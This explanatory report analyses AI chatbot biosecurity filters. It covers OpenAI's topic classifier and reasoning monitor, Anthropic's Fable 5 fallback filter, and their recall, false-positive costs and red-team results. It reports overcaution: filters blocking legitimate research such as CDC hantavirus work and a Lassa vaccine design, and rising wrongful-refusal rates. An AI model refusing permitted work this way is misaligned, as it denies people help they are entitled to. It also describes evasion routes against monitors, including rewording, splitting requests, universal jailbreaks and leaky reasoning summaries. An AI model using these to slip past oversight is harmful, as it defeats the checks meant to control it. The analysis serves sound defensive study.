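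A biology or chemistry question doesn't establish the user's purpose or skill. Skill matters because an answer that adds nothing to an expert's knowledge might get a beginner past an obstacle. The answer's level of detail is also unknown during input screening, because the answer doesn't exist yet. A later check can assess the detail by reading the answer, but information about purpose and skill has to come from somewhere else, such as the account's history or a check on who the user is.

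The policy in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a safety document published with the product, shows how much depends on the answer. It has three main categories of biology content:

- Biological weaponization: help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use.
- High-risk dual-use biology: practical help that would make a real difference to work on self-replicating biological agents, including work on vaccines and medicines. (Dual-use knowledge can serve both good and harmful ends.)
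- Low-risk dual-use biology: general explanations that would not directly enable anyone to do laboratory work.

All three describe the help given, and the same question could get either a general explanation or practical laboratory help. A classifier that reads only the question has to predict which one the chatbot will give.

### OpenAI's topic classifier and reasoning monitor

ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code, came out in July 2025. It was the first product that OpenAI treated as able to give a novice meaningful help in creating a severe biological threat. OpenAI had no definitive evidence of this ability and took the step as a precaution. It trained the model to refuse all weaponization requests and to give no detailed practical help on dual-use topics, and it added a screening system with two stages:

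1. A fast topic classifier decides whether a text is about biology.
2. If it is, a reasoning monitor (a language model that works through a problem before giving a verdict) decides which category the text belongs to, and therefore whether the user may see it.

The system screens the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer. The table gives the published results for each stage.

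| | Topic classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Separate biology from everything else | Separate weaponization and high-risk dual-use content from other biology |
| Test data | A sample resembling ordinary traffic, with machine-made labels | Deliberately difficult cases, labelled by biology experts |
| Recall | 96.0% | 83.8% |
| Precision | 73.7% | 64.7% |

OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold to give a recall of at least 95%. In traffic like the test sample, for every 100 biology texts, the classifier would escalate about 130 texts, of which 96 would be about biology and 34 about something else. Those 34 errors use computing time and perhaps cause a short delay, but they don't block anyone.

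The reasoning monitor's errors matter more, because it makes the final decision. In its test, it caught 84% of the texts it should have flagged, and its precision was 64.7%, meaning that about a third of the texts it flagged were acceptable. The test included jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version of the monitor and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk biology, so it probably catches a higher share of blunt requests. In ordinary traffic, its precision could be lower because harmful requests are much rarer, or higher because most harmless questions are much easier to recognise.

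In August 2025, OpenAI reused both models to screen GPT-5 and republished the figures without testing the monitors again. The two system cards therefore report the same measurements.

The design has since changed mainly in the first stage. For GPT-5.6, released in 2026, OpenAI runs an updated version of the earlier topic classifier and, on two of the three models in the family, activation probes. If any of these flags a text, the reasoning monitor checks it. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also uses probes that look for signs that the model is about to write something harmful. When one fires, the text stops appearing on the user's screen until a separate check finishes. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's most capable widely released model keeps the same arrangement.

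### Why a broad topic is harder to disguise

A narrow filter for the volcano quiz might look for signs of cheating, such as "question 4" or "my teacher wants". A pupil can leave these words out and still get the same answer. A filter for anything about volcanoes is much harder to get past by rewording, because the question must still be recognizably about volcanoes for the bot to give a useful answer. In the earlier formula, a harm filter's score often depends on surface cues, $c(x)$, while a topic filter's score can depend more on the meaning, $m(x)$, which a paraphrase has to preserve.

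The topic classifier's higher published recall fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The two stages were tested on different data, and the reasoning monitor's test data was chosen to be hard. A proper comparison would give both kinds of filter the same requests before and after rewording. Karne's test used requests before and after rewording, but only on guard models, which look for harm.

A broad topic filter still can't detect parts of a task that are unrelated to the topic. For example, a volcano filter won't flag a pupil's request to convert 300 miles to kilometres, even if the pupil needs the answer for a quiz question about how far an ash cloud travelled. Topics also have unclear boundaries, and a borderline biology question could be among the 4% that OpenAI's topic classifier misses.

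The main drawback of a broad topic classifier is that it flags a huge number of harmless questions. Biology includes homework, gardening, diets and symptoms, so a company could hardly block everything the classifier flags and has to pay for a slower model to read it all. If biology made up 5% of traffic, a classifier with the published recall and precision would escalate about 6.5%, slightly more than the 5.5% that Anthropic's probe escalated.

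A broad first stage makes the reasoning monitor harder to bypass, but the monitor still has to make the same narrow judgement that a harm filter would have made at the start. Although it has more computing time and a detailed policy to follow, rewording can still affect its verdict.

### Two stages in series

Suppose the topic classifier escalates 95% of harmful questions and the reasoning monitor would flag 90% of them. If their errors are independent, the share that the system catches is

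$$0.95 \times 0.90 = 0.855$$

Of every 100 harmful questions, the topic classifier misses 5 and the monitor misses another 9.5. As in Anthropic's cascade, a better monitor can reduce only the monitor's misses, so a harmful question that the topic classifier misses gets through unless a later check on the answer catches it.

Multiplying OpenAI's own figures for 2025 ($0.960 \times 0.838 = 0.804$) does not give a good estimate of the system's recall, because the 96.0% covers all biology, most of it harmless, and the 83.8% covers only difficult cases.

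A company could instead flag a question when either classifier fires. The table compares the two rules, assuming that the first classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless questions and the second 2%.

| | Both must flag | Either one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, independent errors | 85.5% | 99.5% |
| Recall, any overlap in errors | 85% to 90% | 95% to 100% |
| False-positive rate, independent errors | 0.1% | 6.9% |
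| False-positive rate, any overlap in errors | 0% to 2% | 5% to 7% |

If the errors are independent, the either-one rule catches far more harmful questions but wrongly flags about 70 times as many harmless ones. But the errors probably overlap, because wording that hides a question's topic often hides its harm too. Overlap moves recall towards 90% for the series and 95% for the either-one rule, so the real gap in recall is likely to be smaller than the one in the first row.

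A wording has to fool both stages to evade the either-one rule, whereas fooling one is enough when the stages run in series.

The newer OpenAI design combines the two rules. Any topic classifier can escalate a text, but the reasoning monitor has to confirm the flag. With two topic classifiers that each catch 95% of harmful questions and make independent errors, the recall is

$$(1 - 0.05^2) \times 0.90 = 0.898$$

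The second classifier raises recall above 0.855 only if it catches some of the questions the first one misses. Anthropic found that a probe and a separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, so pairing them is sensible. Using both also leads to more escalations. If each classifier wrongly escalates 5% of harmless questions, the two together escalate up to 10%, though most affected users would notice at most a delay.

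### What the answer adds

OpenAI measured the recall of the whole system for GPT-5.6, so there is no need to multiply figures from different tests. The test contained difficult cases from real traffic, conversations from the company's own investigations and synthetic examples, checked by subject experts. For biology, recall was 87.7% on prompts, 89.7% on generated text and 94.8% overall.

The system card doesn't define "overall". Because the figure is higher than the other two, it presumably counts a conversation as caught if the system flags either the prompt or the generated text. If all three figures cover the same conversations, the prompt check missed 12.3% of them and both checks missed 5.2%. The check on generated text therefore caught

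$$\frac{12.3 - 5.2}{12.3} \approx 58\%$$

of the conversations that the prompt check had missed. That is a large contribution from a later layer, but it is well below the 89.7% that this check catches in general. If the two checks made independent errors, they would both miss only about 1.3% of conversations, a quarter of the actual figure. The conversations with the least revealing questions seem to have less revealing answers too.

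The card reports these recall figures without precision or a false-positive rate, which makes them hard to judge. It also gives separate results for biology and cybersecurity but none for chemistry, so the system's performance in screening chemistry questions is unknown.

### Results from outside testers

SecureBio tested refusals with its BioTIER prompts, which are sorted by risk. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards on, refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thinks a chatbot should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the previous family, refused 66.2% and allowed 99%. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the best models refuse over 90% of high-risk prompts by combining their own refusals with separate filters.

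The 66.2% and 82.9% scores may not be directly comparable. OpenAI states that its biology filters were off when SecureBio assessed GPT-5.6 Sol. If they were also off during the refusal test, part of the improvement comes from switching them on. The remaining 17% of high-risk requests did not necessarily get dangerous answers. SecureBio decided which requests counted as high-risk, and it may define the term differently from OpenAI. It has also pointed out that the answers a model gives instead of refusing can vary a lot in risk.

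BioTIER is a fixed set of prompts, but people have also tried to break the system by revising their attempts. The most detailed published results are for GPT-5. OpenAI hired 19 people with doctorates in biology, who reported 46 possible jailbreaks after about 380 hours of work. Three reports contained specific, practically useful information, and OpenAI says its check on the generated answer would have blocked all three.

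In a larger test on the security company Gray Swan's platform, 28,367 attempts led to 277 detailed reports of jailbreaks, a success rate of about 1%. OpenAI sorted them into six types and examined ten examples of each. The answer check would have blocked 58 of the 60, and the other two were not harmful. This result is encouraging for output screening, although the ten examples of each type are not independent tests. OpenAI describes what the check would have done with finished attacks, so the attackers apparently had no chance to revise them in response to being blocked.

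Testers with more inside information did better. When the British government's AI Security Institute tested ChatGPT agent, OpenAI let it see the policy text and the monitors' reasoning. Over four rounds of testing, the institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions, and OpenAI patched them all. The institute later found a jailbreak that got past every layer of GPT-5's safeguards. OpenAI said it was patching this one too, and argued that anyone developing such an attack would have set off many flags and lost their account.

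In 40 hours of testing, the research organisation FAR.AI found three ways past some of ChatGPT agent's safety layers, but none past all of them. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasons and uses tools, and that this monitoring could become a single point of failure. In 80 hours with GPT-5, FAR.AI found one possible way past the whole monitoring system, but the answers it got that way were much worse, as with the disguised requests in Anthropic's tests.

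Outside attacks on the newest models provide less evidence about biology. Every universal jailbreak that OpenAI describes from the institute's tests of GPT-5.6 was in cybersecurity. Four private companies found no jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra that met the criteria for a serious one, but OpenAI explains those criteria in detail only for cybersecurity.

### What to do with a flagged question

Refusing a flagged question is only one option, and a company can combine several. The actions differ in the kinds of evasion they address.

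| Action | Evasion it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Altered spelling or rewording that the classifier still recognises | The user learns which wording failed |
| Give a general answer | Rewording that hides the purpose | General answers can add up |
| Use a less capable model | Splitting a task into many requests | Honest experts get worse help |
| Monitor the answer more closely | A harmless-looking question with a harmful answer | Delays, and no view of other accounts |
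| Send the account to human review | Repeated revision, and splitting across conversations | Slow, and the user can open a new account |
| Offer verified access | None directly, but it reduces wrongful blocks | Stolen accounts and dishonest insiders |

Refusals slow attackers down. In the Gray Swan test, the system blocked them about once every four messages. But a refusal also gives users the feedback they need to revise the question, as in an adaptive test.

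A general answer reveals less about where the limit lies. The tutoring bot could explain that trapped gas makes some volcanoes explode, but not write the full answer to the quiz question. That response suits a curious pupil and gives less help to one who is cheating, so the bot doesn't have to guess which one is asking.

GPT-6 Astra gives safe answers more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even without the monitors. On difficult test prompts, OpenAI rated 97.0% of Astra's responses to dual-use requests as safe, compared with 91.1% of Sol's. Astra also wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless requests, up from 1.1% for Sol.

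Sending borderline questions to a less capable model limits the damage from split-up requests, because each part gets a less expert answer. Anthropic's classifiers did this in one of the company's published biology cases. The protection depends on how much weaker that model is, and other companies' models may be stronger.

The main limit of input screening is that the answer is still unknown, and closer monitoring addresses this most directly. With GPT-5, OpenAI may withhold the whole answer from a user it has already flagged until the monitor has checked it. The system can then answer an ambiguous question without showing the user anything unchecked. But monitoring has to cover everything the user sees. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT agent could briefly show disallowed information in a summary of its reasoning even when the system blocked the final answer, although it expected such summaries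 to contain too little detail to do much harm.

Human reviewers can take a user's repeated attempts into account. To test this review, OpenAI sent two days of its testers' traffic through its normal enforcement process. Every tester active on those days reached the queue for high-risk accounts, and reviewers banned them all. The testers were attacking the system intensively, so this doesn't show that review would catch someone who sends a few careful questions a week. OpenAI also doesn't report how many honest users were in the same queue.

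OpenAI can also treat later questions from a suspicious account more strictly. It trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, more cautious limit on dual-use biology that the company can switch on in high-risk situations. OpenAI also asks developers who build apps on its models to label each end user with an identifier, so that it can block one person without cutting off the whole app.

None of these measures fully solves the problem of split-up requests, and input screening alone can do little about them. OpenAI considers it unlikely that users could assemble dangerous information from harmless pieces, based on a test of people without a background in biology. They took two one-hour quizzes on creating harmful biological agents, one with ordinary web resources and one with ChatGPT agent. On one subject, the average score was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On the other, it was 37.8% without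 the agent and 36.9% with it.

These results make a large benefit unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible. Combining the published margins of error gives a difference of between about −3 and 15 percentage points for the first subject and between −13 and 11 for the second. An hour-long quiz is also weak evidence about someone who collects information over many sessions, and OpenAI expects serious misuse to take weeks or months. A stateful monitor addresses that risk more directly.

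Verified access lets a provider check who is asking and why, which it can't reliably learn from the question alone. OpenAI's current programme, Trusted Access for Biology Research, is for organisations. OpenAI checks the institution and the intended use, then allows more detailed dual-use answers while still monitoring the traffic and blocking the most dangerous kinds of help. In the school example, a teacher's account could get full model answers to the quiz while the pupils' accounts could not.

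Giving verified users looser limits lets a company keep strict ones for everyone else while hindering research less. However, it doesn't make the classifiers harder to evade, and it gives attackers a reason to steal or misuse a verified account. OpenAI accepts that the safety of the whole system then depends partly on the participants' security. Because the programme admits only organisations, a student or independent researcher with a legitimate question is still subject to the ordinary filter.

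## What wrongly blocked questions cost

Even a very accurate filter flags far more legitimate questions than harmful ones, because so few people ask harmful questions.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose 10 of every million exchanges with a chatbot are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. Anthropic's newest weapons classifiers flagged about that share of real traffic. In a million exchanges, the filter catches 9 or 10 harmful ones and wrongly flags about 500 harmless ones. About 98% of its flags are therefore wrong, although it judges more than 99.9% of all exchanges correctly.

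If $\pi$ is the share of exchanges that are harmful, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct (the precision) is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

The table applies this to a million exchanges, with a recall of 95% throughout.

| Harmful exchanges | False-positive rate | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
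| 10 | 0.05% | 9.5 | 500 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 9.5 | 100,000 | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 0.05% | 95,000 | 450 | 99.5% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 95,000 | 90,000 | 51% |

At a false-positive rate of 10%, the limit in the Oxford benchmark, a classifier raises about 10,500 false flags for every correct one when misuse is rare. The last two rows are more like a test set, where a tenth or more of the texts may be harmful. Precision on such a set is a poor predictor of precision in ordinary traffic.

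Better recall would hardly help, since even perfect recall would catch only half a harmful exchange more per million. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000. That rate would also be hard to verify, because a tester would need more than 300,000 harmless exchanges without a single false alarm. A filter that raises no false alarms on $n$ harmless exchanges could still have a true false-positive rate as high as about $3/n$ (with 95% confidence).

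### The biology filter on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic deliberately accepted many false alarms when it launched Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, on 9 June 2026. Its earlier filters had blocked a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic said it was no longer certain this was enough, because well-resourced groups might want help with risky research and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models of this class predicted a property of viruses used in gene therapy better than specialised protein models did, without explicit training for the task.

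Anthropic set Fable's filter to catch most questions about biology and chemistry. Flagged questions went to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user received a notice. Anthropic calls this handover a fallback. It wanted to release Fable quickly, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards", and hoped to narrow them soon.

According to Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. That figure covers the filters for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity, and for attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. If the biology and chemistry filters accounted for a fifth of a 5% total, they would have affected 10,000 sessions in every million.

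The rerouting drew complaints immediately. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash from AI researchers. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* cites user reports that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a revised biology classifier in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Over several weeks, the company had rewritten the classifier's constitution (its written rules on what to allow and block) to describe harmless uses in detail. It asked internal and outside experts for comments, then retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

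The change mainly helped people asking about symptoms, lab results or school biology, and clinicians could also get more help. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted, and questions about them now went to a newer model, Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. As a safety margin, the filter also still blocked some questions that were very likely harmless. Anthropic gave no separate figure for chemistry, which the launch filter had also covered.

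Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, still blocked most biology research tasks, although it blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). The earlier reduction left 15% of the original fallbacks. If the two reductions are comparable, 9% now remain (0.15 × 0.60).

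### What the 85% figure measures

Anthropic has described the 85% drop in two ways. In August, it said that all biology-related fallbacks had fallen by 85%. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gave the same figure for flags on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The second description is narrower because it excludes researchers' questions, which the filter is still meant to catch.

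Either way, the figure is relative. R&D World points out that Anthropic published neither an absolute false-positive rate nor the makeup of the test set.

A drop in fallbacks also doesn't show which questions now get through. Suppose the original filter caused 1,000 fallbacks and the revised one causes 150 on the same traffic. If all 850 newly allowed questions are harmless, at least 85% of the original flags were false alarms. If Anthropic still means to restrict 10 of the 850, the reduction is still 85%, but the filter now misses 10 questions it used to catch.

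The published evidence does not suggest that evasion increased, but it includes no measurement that would rule out an increase. In August, Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research, but it gave no recall or evasion rate. Its September announcement describes outside attempts to break the cybersecurity safeguards but no equivalent test for biology. Help Net Security reports the company's claim that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, but gives no figure.

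### What a fallback takes away

If a question about a blood test is sent to a less capable model, that model may answer just as well, so the user may lose almost nothing. The loss can be much larger for research. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of AI agents on scientific research tasks, Fable 5.1 scores 52.6% and Opus 5 scores 29.0% in Anthropic's September figures. Fable 5.2 scores 74.6%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, but flagged biology questions still go to Opus 5.

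The gap between the two models therefore grew from about 24 points to 46 between September and November. If the loss from each fallback grew in proportion, the total loss would have risen by about 16% despite a 40% cut in fallbacks (0.60 × 45.6 / 23.6 ≈ 1.16). This is a crude estimate, because the test isn't limited to biology and many blocked questions are much easier than its tasks. Still, counting fallbacks alone can make researchers' losses from a filter appear to shrink when they are growing.

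On the same test, Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 but has looser safeguards for vetted organisations, scores 75.3%, only 0.7 points more than Fable. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene. In the September results, the standard error was about 4 points per model, so a gap this small could easily be chance. The result suggests that the safeguards reduce performance only slightly across a broad mix of scientific tasks. They could hinder a virologist far more, because that whole subject is restricted.

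### Reported cases of blocked research

The best-known case involves the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, states that Claude's restrictions blocked CDC researchers working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak. It doesn't say how many questions Claude blocked, which version the researchers used or whether the blocks delayed the outbreak response.

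The case is sometimes hard to separate from the complaints about Fable, but an older filter may have been responsible, because Fable was available for at most about two weeks of the CDC's response to the hantavirus outbreak. *As hantavirus outbreak unfolds, the CDC is missing in action, experts say* (Stobbe, 2026) described the outbreak on 9 May, a month before Fable's launch. By 24 June, the CDC was about to end its response, according to a news report that the health-care publication AJMC cites.

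In a second case, a vaccine researcher asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek to help design a Lassa fever vaccine in response to a call from the Nigerian government. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the work as sensitive and limited their help. DeepSeek helped substantially more, and the researcher now plans to test the design in the laboratory. The researcher supports safeguards but asks whether they reduce risk if they only send people to another chatbot, and worries that scientists in poorer countries will be held back more. Verified access did not at first resolve the worry about poorer countries, because only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 when it came out in September.

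This comparison is one person's account and omits the exact questions and model versions, and nobody has reported whether DeepSeek's help was any good. The two cases show that filters can obstruct legitimate work, but not how often. A count of fallbacks can't show that either, because it doesn't include who asked or what happened to the work afterwards.

Sometimes even an investigation can't establish whether a block was a mistake, as with the biology accounts that Anthropic closed in 2026. Some users had hidden their location or the purpose of their work, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. Hiding these details was a reason to close the accounts, but it doesn't prove that the research was malicious. The disclosure met some scepticism, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. The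 same flags raise either recall or the false-positive rate, depending on how a tester labels such cases.

### How broad a filter should be

The developers argue that one missed request could contribute to a catastrophe, whereas a wrong block usually wastes a little of someone's time. Anthropic's own tests indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities not available elsewhere. The company also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes, and argues that skilled users can make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

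Blocking scientists' questions can hold up valuable work. A delayed vaccine or treatment also harms people, and nobody records that harm as a safety incident. Anthropic accepts much of this. It says biology and medicine offer AI's greatest opportunity to do good, and its head of life sciences told Reuters that the company is "always balancing these things".

A simple calculation shows what the two sides would have to disagree about. Let $H$ be the average harm that a flagged harmful exchange would cause, $q$ the chance that blocking it prevents the harm, and $c$ the cost of a wrong block. If $p$ is the precision, blocking does more good than harm when

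$$qH > \frac{1-p}{p}\,c$$

With 10 harmful exchanges per million, the fraction on the right is about 53 at a false-positive rate of 0.05% and 10,500 at 10%. The table shows the average harm, in hours of work, that each correct block must prevent.

| Cost of a wrong block | False-positive rate 0.05% | False-positive rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 18 hours | 3,500 hours |
| 80 hours | 4,200 hours | 842,000 hours |

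Suppose the world would lose 10 billion hours of work to an engineered outbreak, and each harmful exchange has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one. The average harm $H$ is then 10,000 hours. If blocking always prevents the harm, even the filter with a 10% false-positive rate is worthwhile when a wrong block wastes 20 minutes. But if nine in ten blocked users get the same help elsewhere, $qH$ is only 1,000 hours. At 20 minutes per wrong block, the filter with a 0.05% rate still passes the test, but the one with a 10% rate fails. If each wrong block wastes two weeks of a scientist's time, both filters fail.

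These inputs are invented, and no source measures any of them well, but they show why the Lassa researcher's question matters. If the other chatbot is as capable as the one that refused, $q$ is low and much of the disruption to research brings no safety benefit. If it is much weaker, blocking still removes some of the danger. The harm is uncertain too. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the next risk tier in its own policy, and it disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks. A fallback also lowers $c$ compared with a refusal, since the user still gets an answer.

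Averages can also make a broad filter look better than it is. Suppose 10 in every million exchanges are harmful, and a company widens its filter so that recall rises from 95% to 97% and the false-positive rate from 0.05% to 1%. The wider filter makes about 1,000 false flags for each correct one. But widening it catches only 0.2 more harmful exchanges per million and flags 9,500 more harmless ones, or 47,500 for each additional catch. The decision to widen the filter should depend on this second ratio.

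Some of the disagreement is about what the alternative would have been. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that without a cautious filter, users would have had the older Opus model all the time instead of in 5% of cases. Anthropic also says that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. This is a good defence of the launch, because biologists would have had only the older model during such a delay and so lost little from the early release apart from interrupted sessions. It is a weaker defence of the limits still in place in November. By then, the alternative was a more precise filter or wider verified access, and professional researchers without that access had been waiting for five months.

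### How a narrower filter can make rewording easier

A filter that blocks a whole topic is harder to evade by rewording, as the volcano quiz illustrated. A narrower filter has to separate harmless questions from restricted ones within the topic, where a small change in wording can matter more.

Suppose the tutoring bot's first filter flags everything about volcanoes, and its revised filter lets through questions asked out of curiosity but is still meant to flag quiz questions. The log-odds in the table are invented, and each filter flags a question when its value is above 0.

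| Question | Broad filter | Narrower filter |
|---|---|---|
| A curious question about volcanoes | 1, flagged | −2, allowed |
| A quiz question in its original wording | 4, flagged | 2, flagged |
| The same quiz question, worded as curiosity | 1, flagged | −1, allowed |

Rewording lowers the score by 3 with both filters, but only the narrower one lets the quiz question through. A test using only the original wording would show no difference in recall. The statement that a revised classifier still generally catches restricted content could be true with either result for reworded questions.

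Narrowing a filter doesn't always help it catch more harmful requests. Raising the threshold alone can't do that, and will probably make the filter catch fewer. Retraining can do better, because the classifier may learn to recognise a question's purpose and rely less on its wording. Anthropic says its August revision made the classifier better at subtle distinctions, which would be an improvement of this kind. But the company also uses broad limits to compensate for weaknesses. In its safety documentation for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity while it works on its classifiers' robustness and false-positive rate.

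To find out which effect is larger, a tester would give both versions of a filter the same restricted requests, in their original wording and in rewordings that experts have checked for meaning. The tester should measure evasion rates at the thresholds in actual use and report biology and chemistry separately. An adaptive test should give people the same time, feedback and number of attempts against each version. Testing the new filter only with rewordings that worked against the old one is not enough, because the new exceptions for harmless uses may create new ways to evade it.

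The test also has to be large enough. If the old filter misses 5% of 600 reworded requests and the new one misses 8% of another 600, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.8 points, nearly as large as the 3-point difference. Testing both filters on the same 600 requests would usually make the comparison more precise.

Random checks of ordinary traffic can't replace such a test, because misses are too rare. With 10 harmful exchanges per million and a recall of 95%, reviewers would find, on average, one miss in every two million unflagged exchanges they read. A more efficient check is to run the same stored traffic through both filters and have experts read a random sample of the questions that only the old filter flagged. If a sample of 600 contains no restricted questions, they probably make up less than 0.5% of that group. Anthropic could do this, because by default it keeps traffic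 on these models for 30 days, partly to identify false positives. It would need to repeat the check some weeks after the change, because traffic stored before the change contains no attempts to exploit the new boundary.
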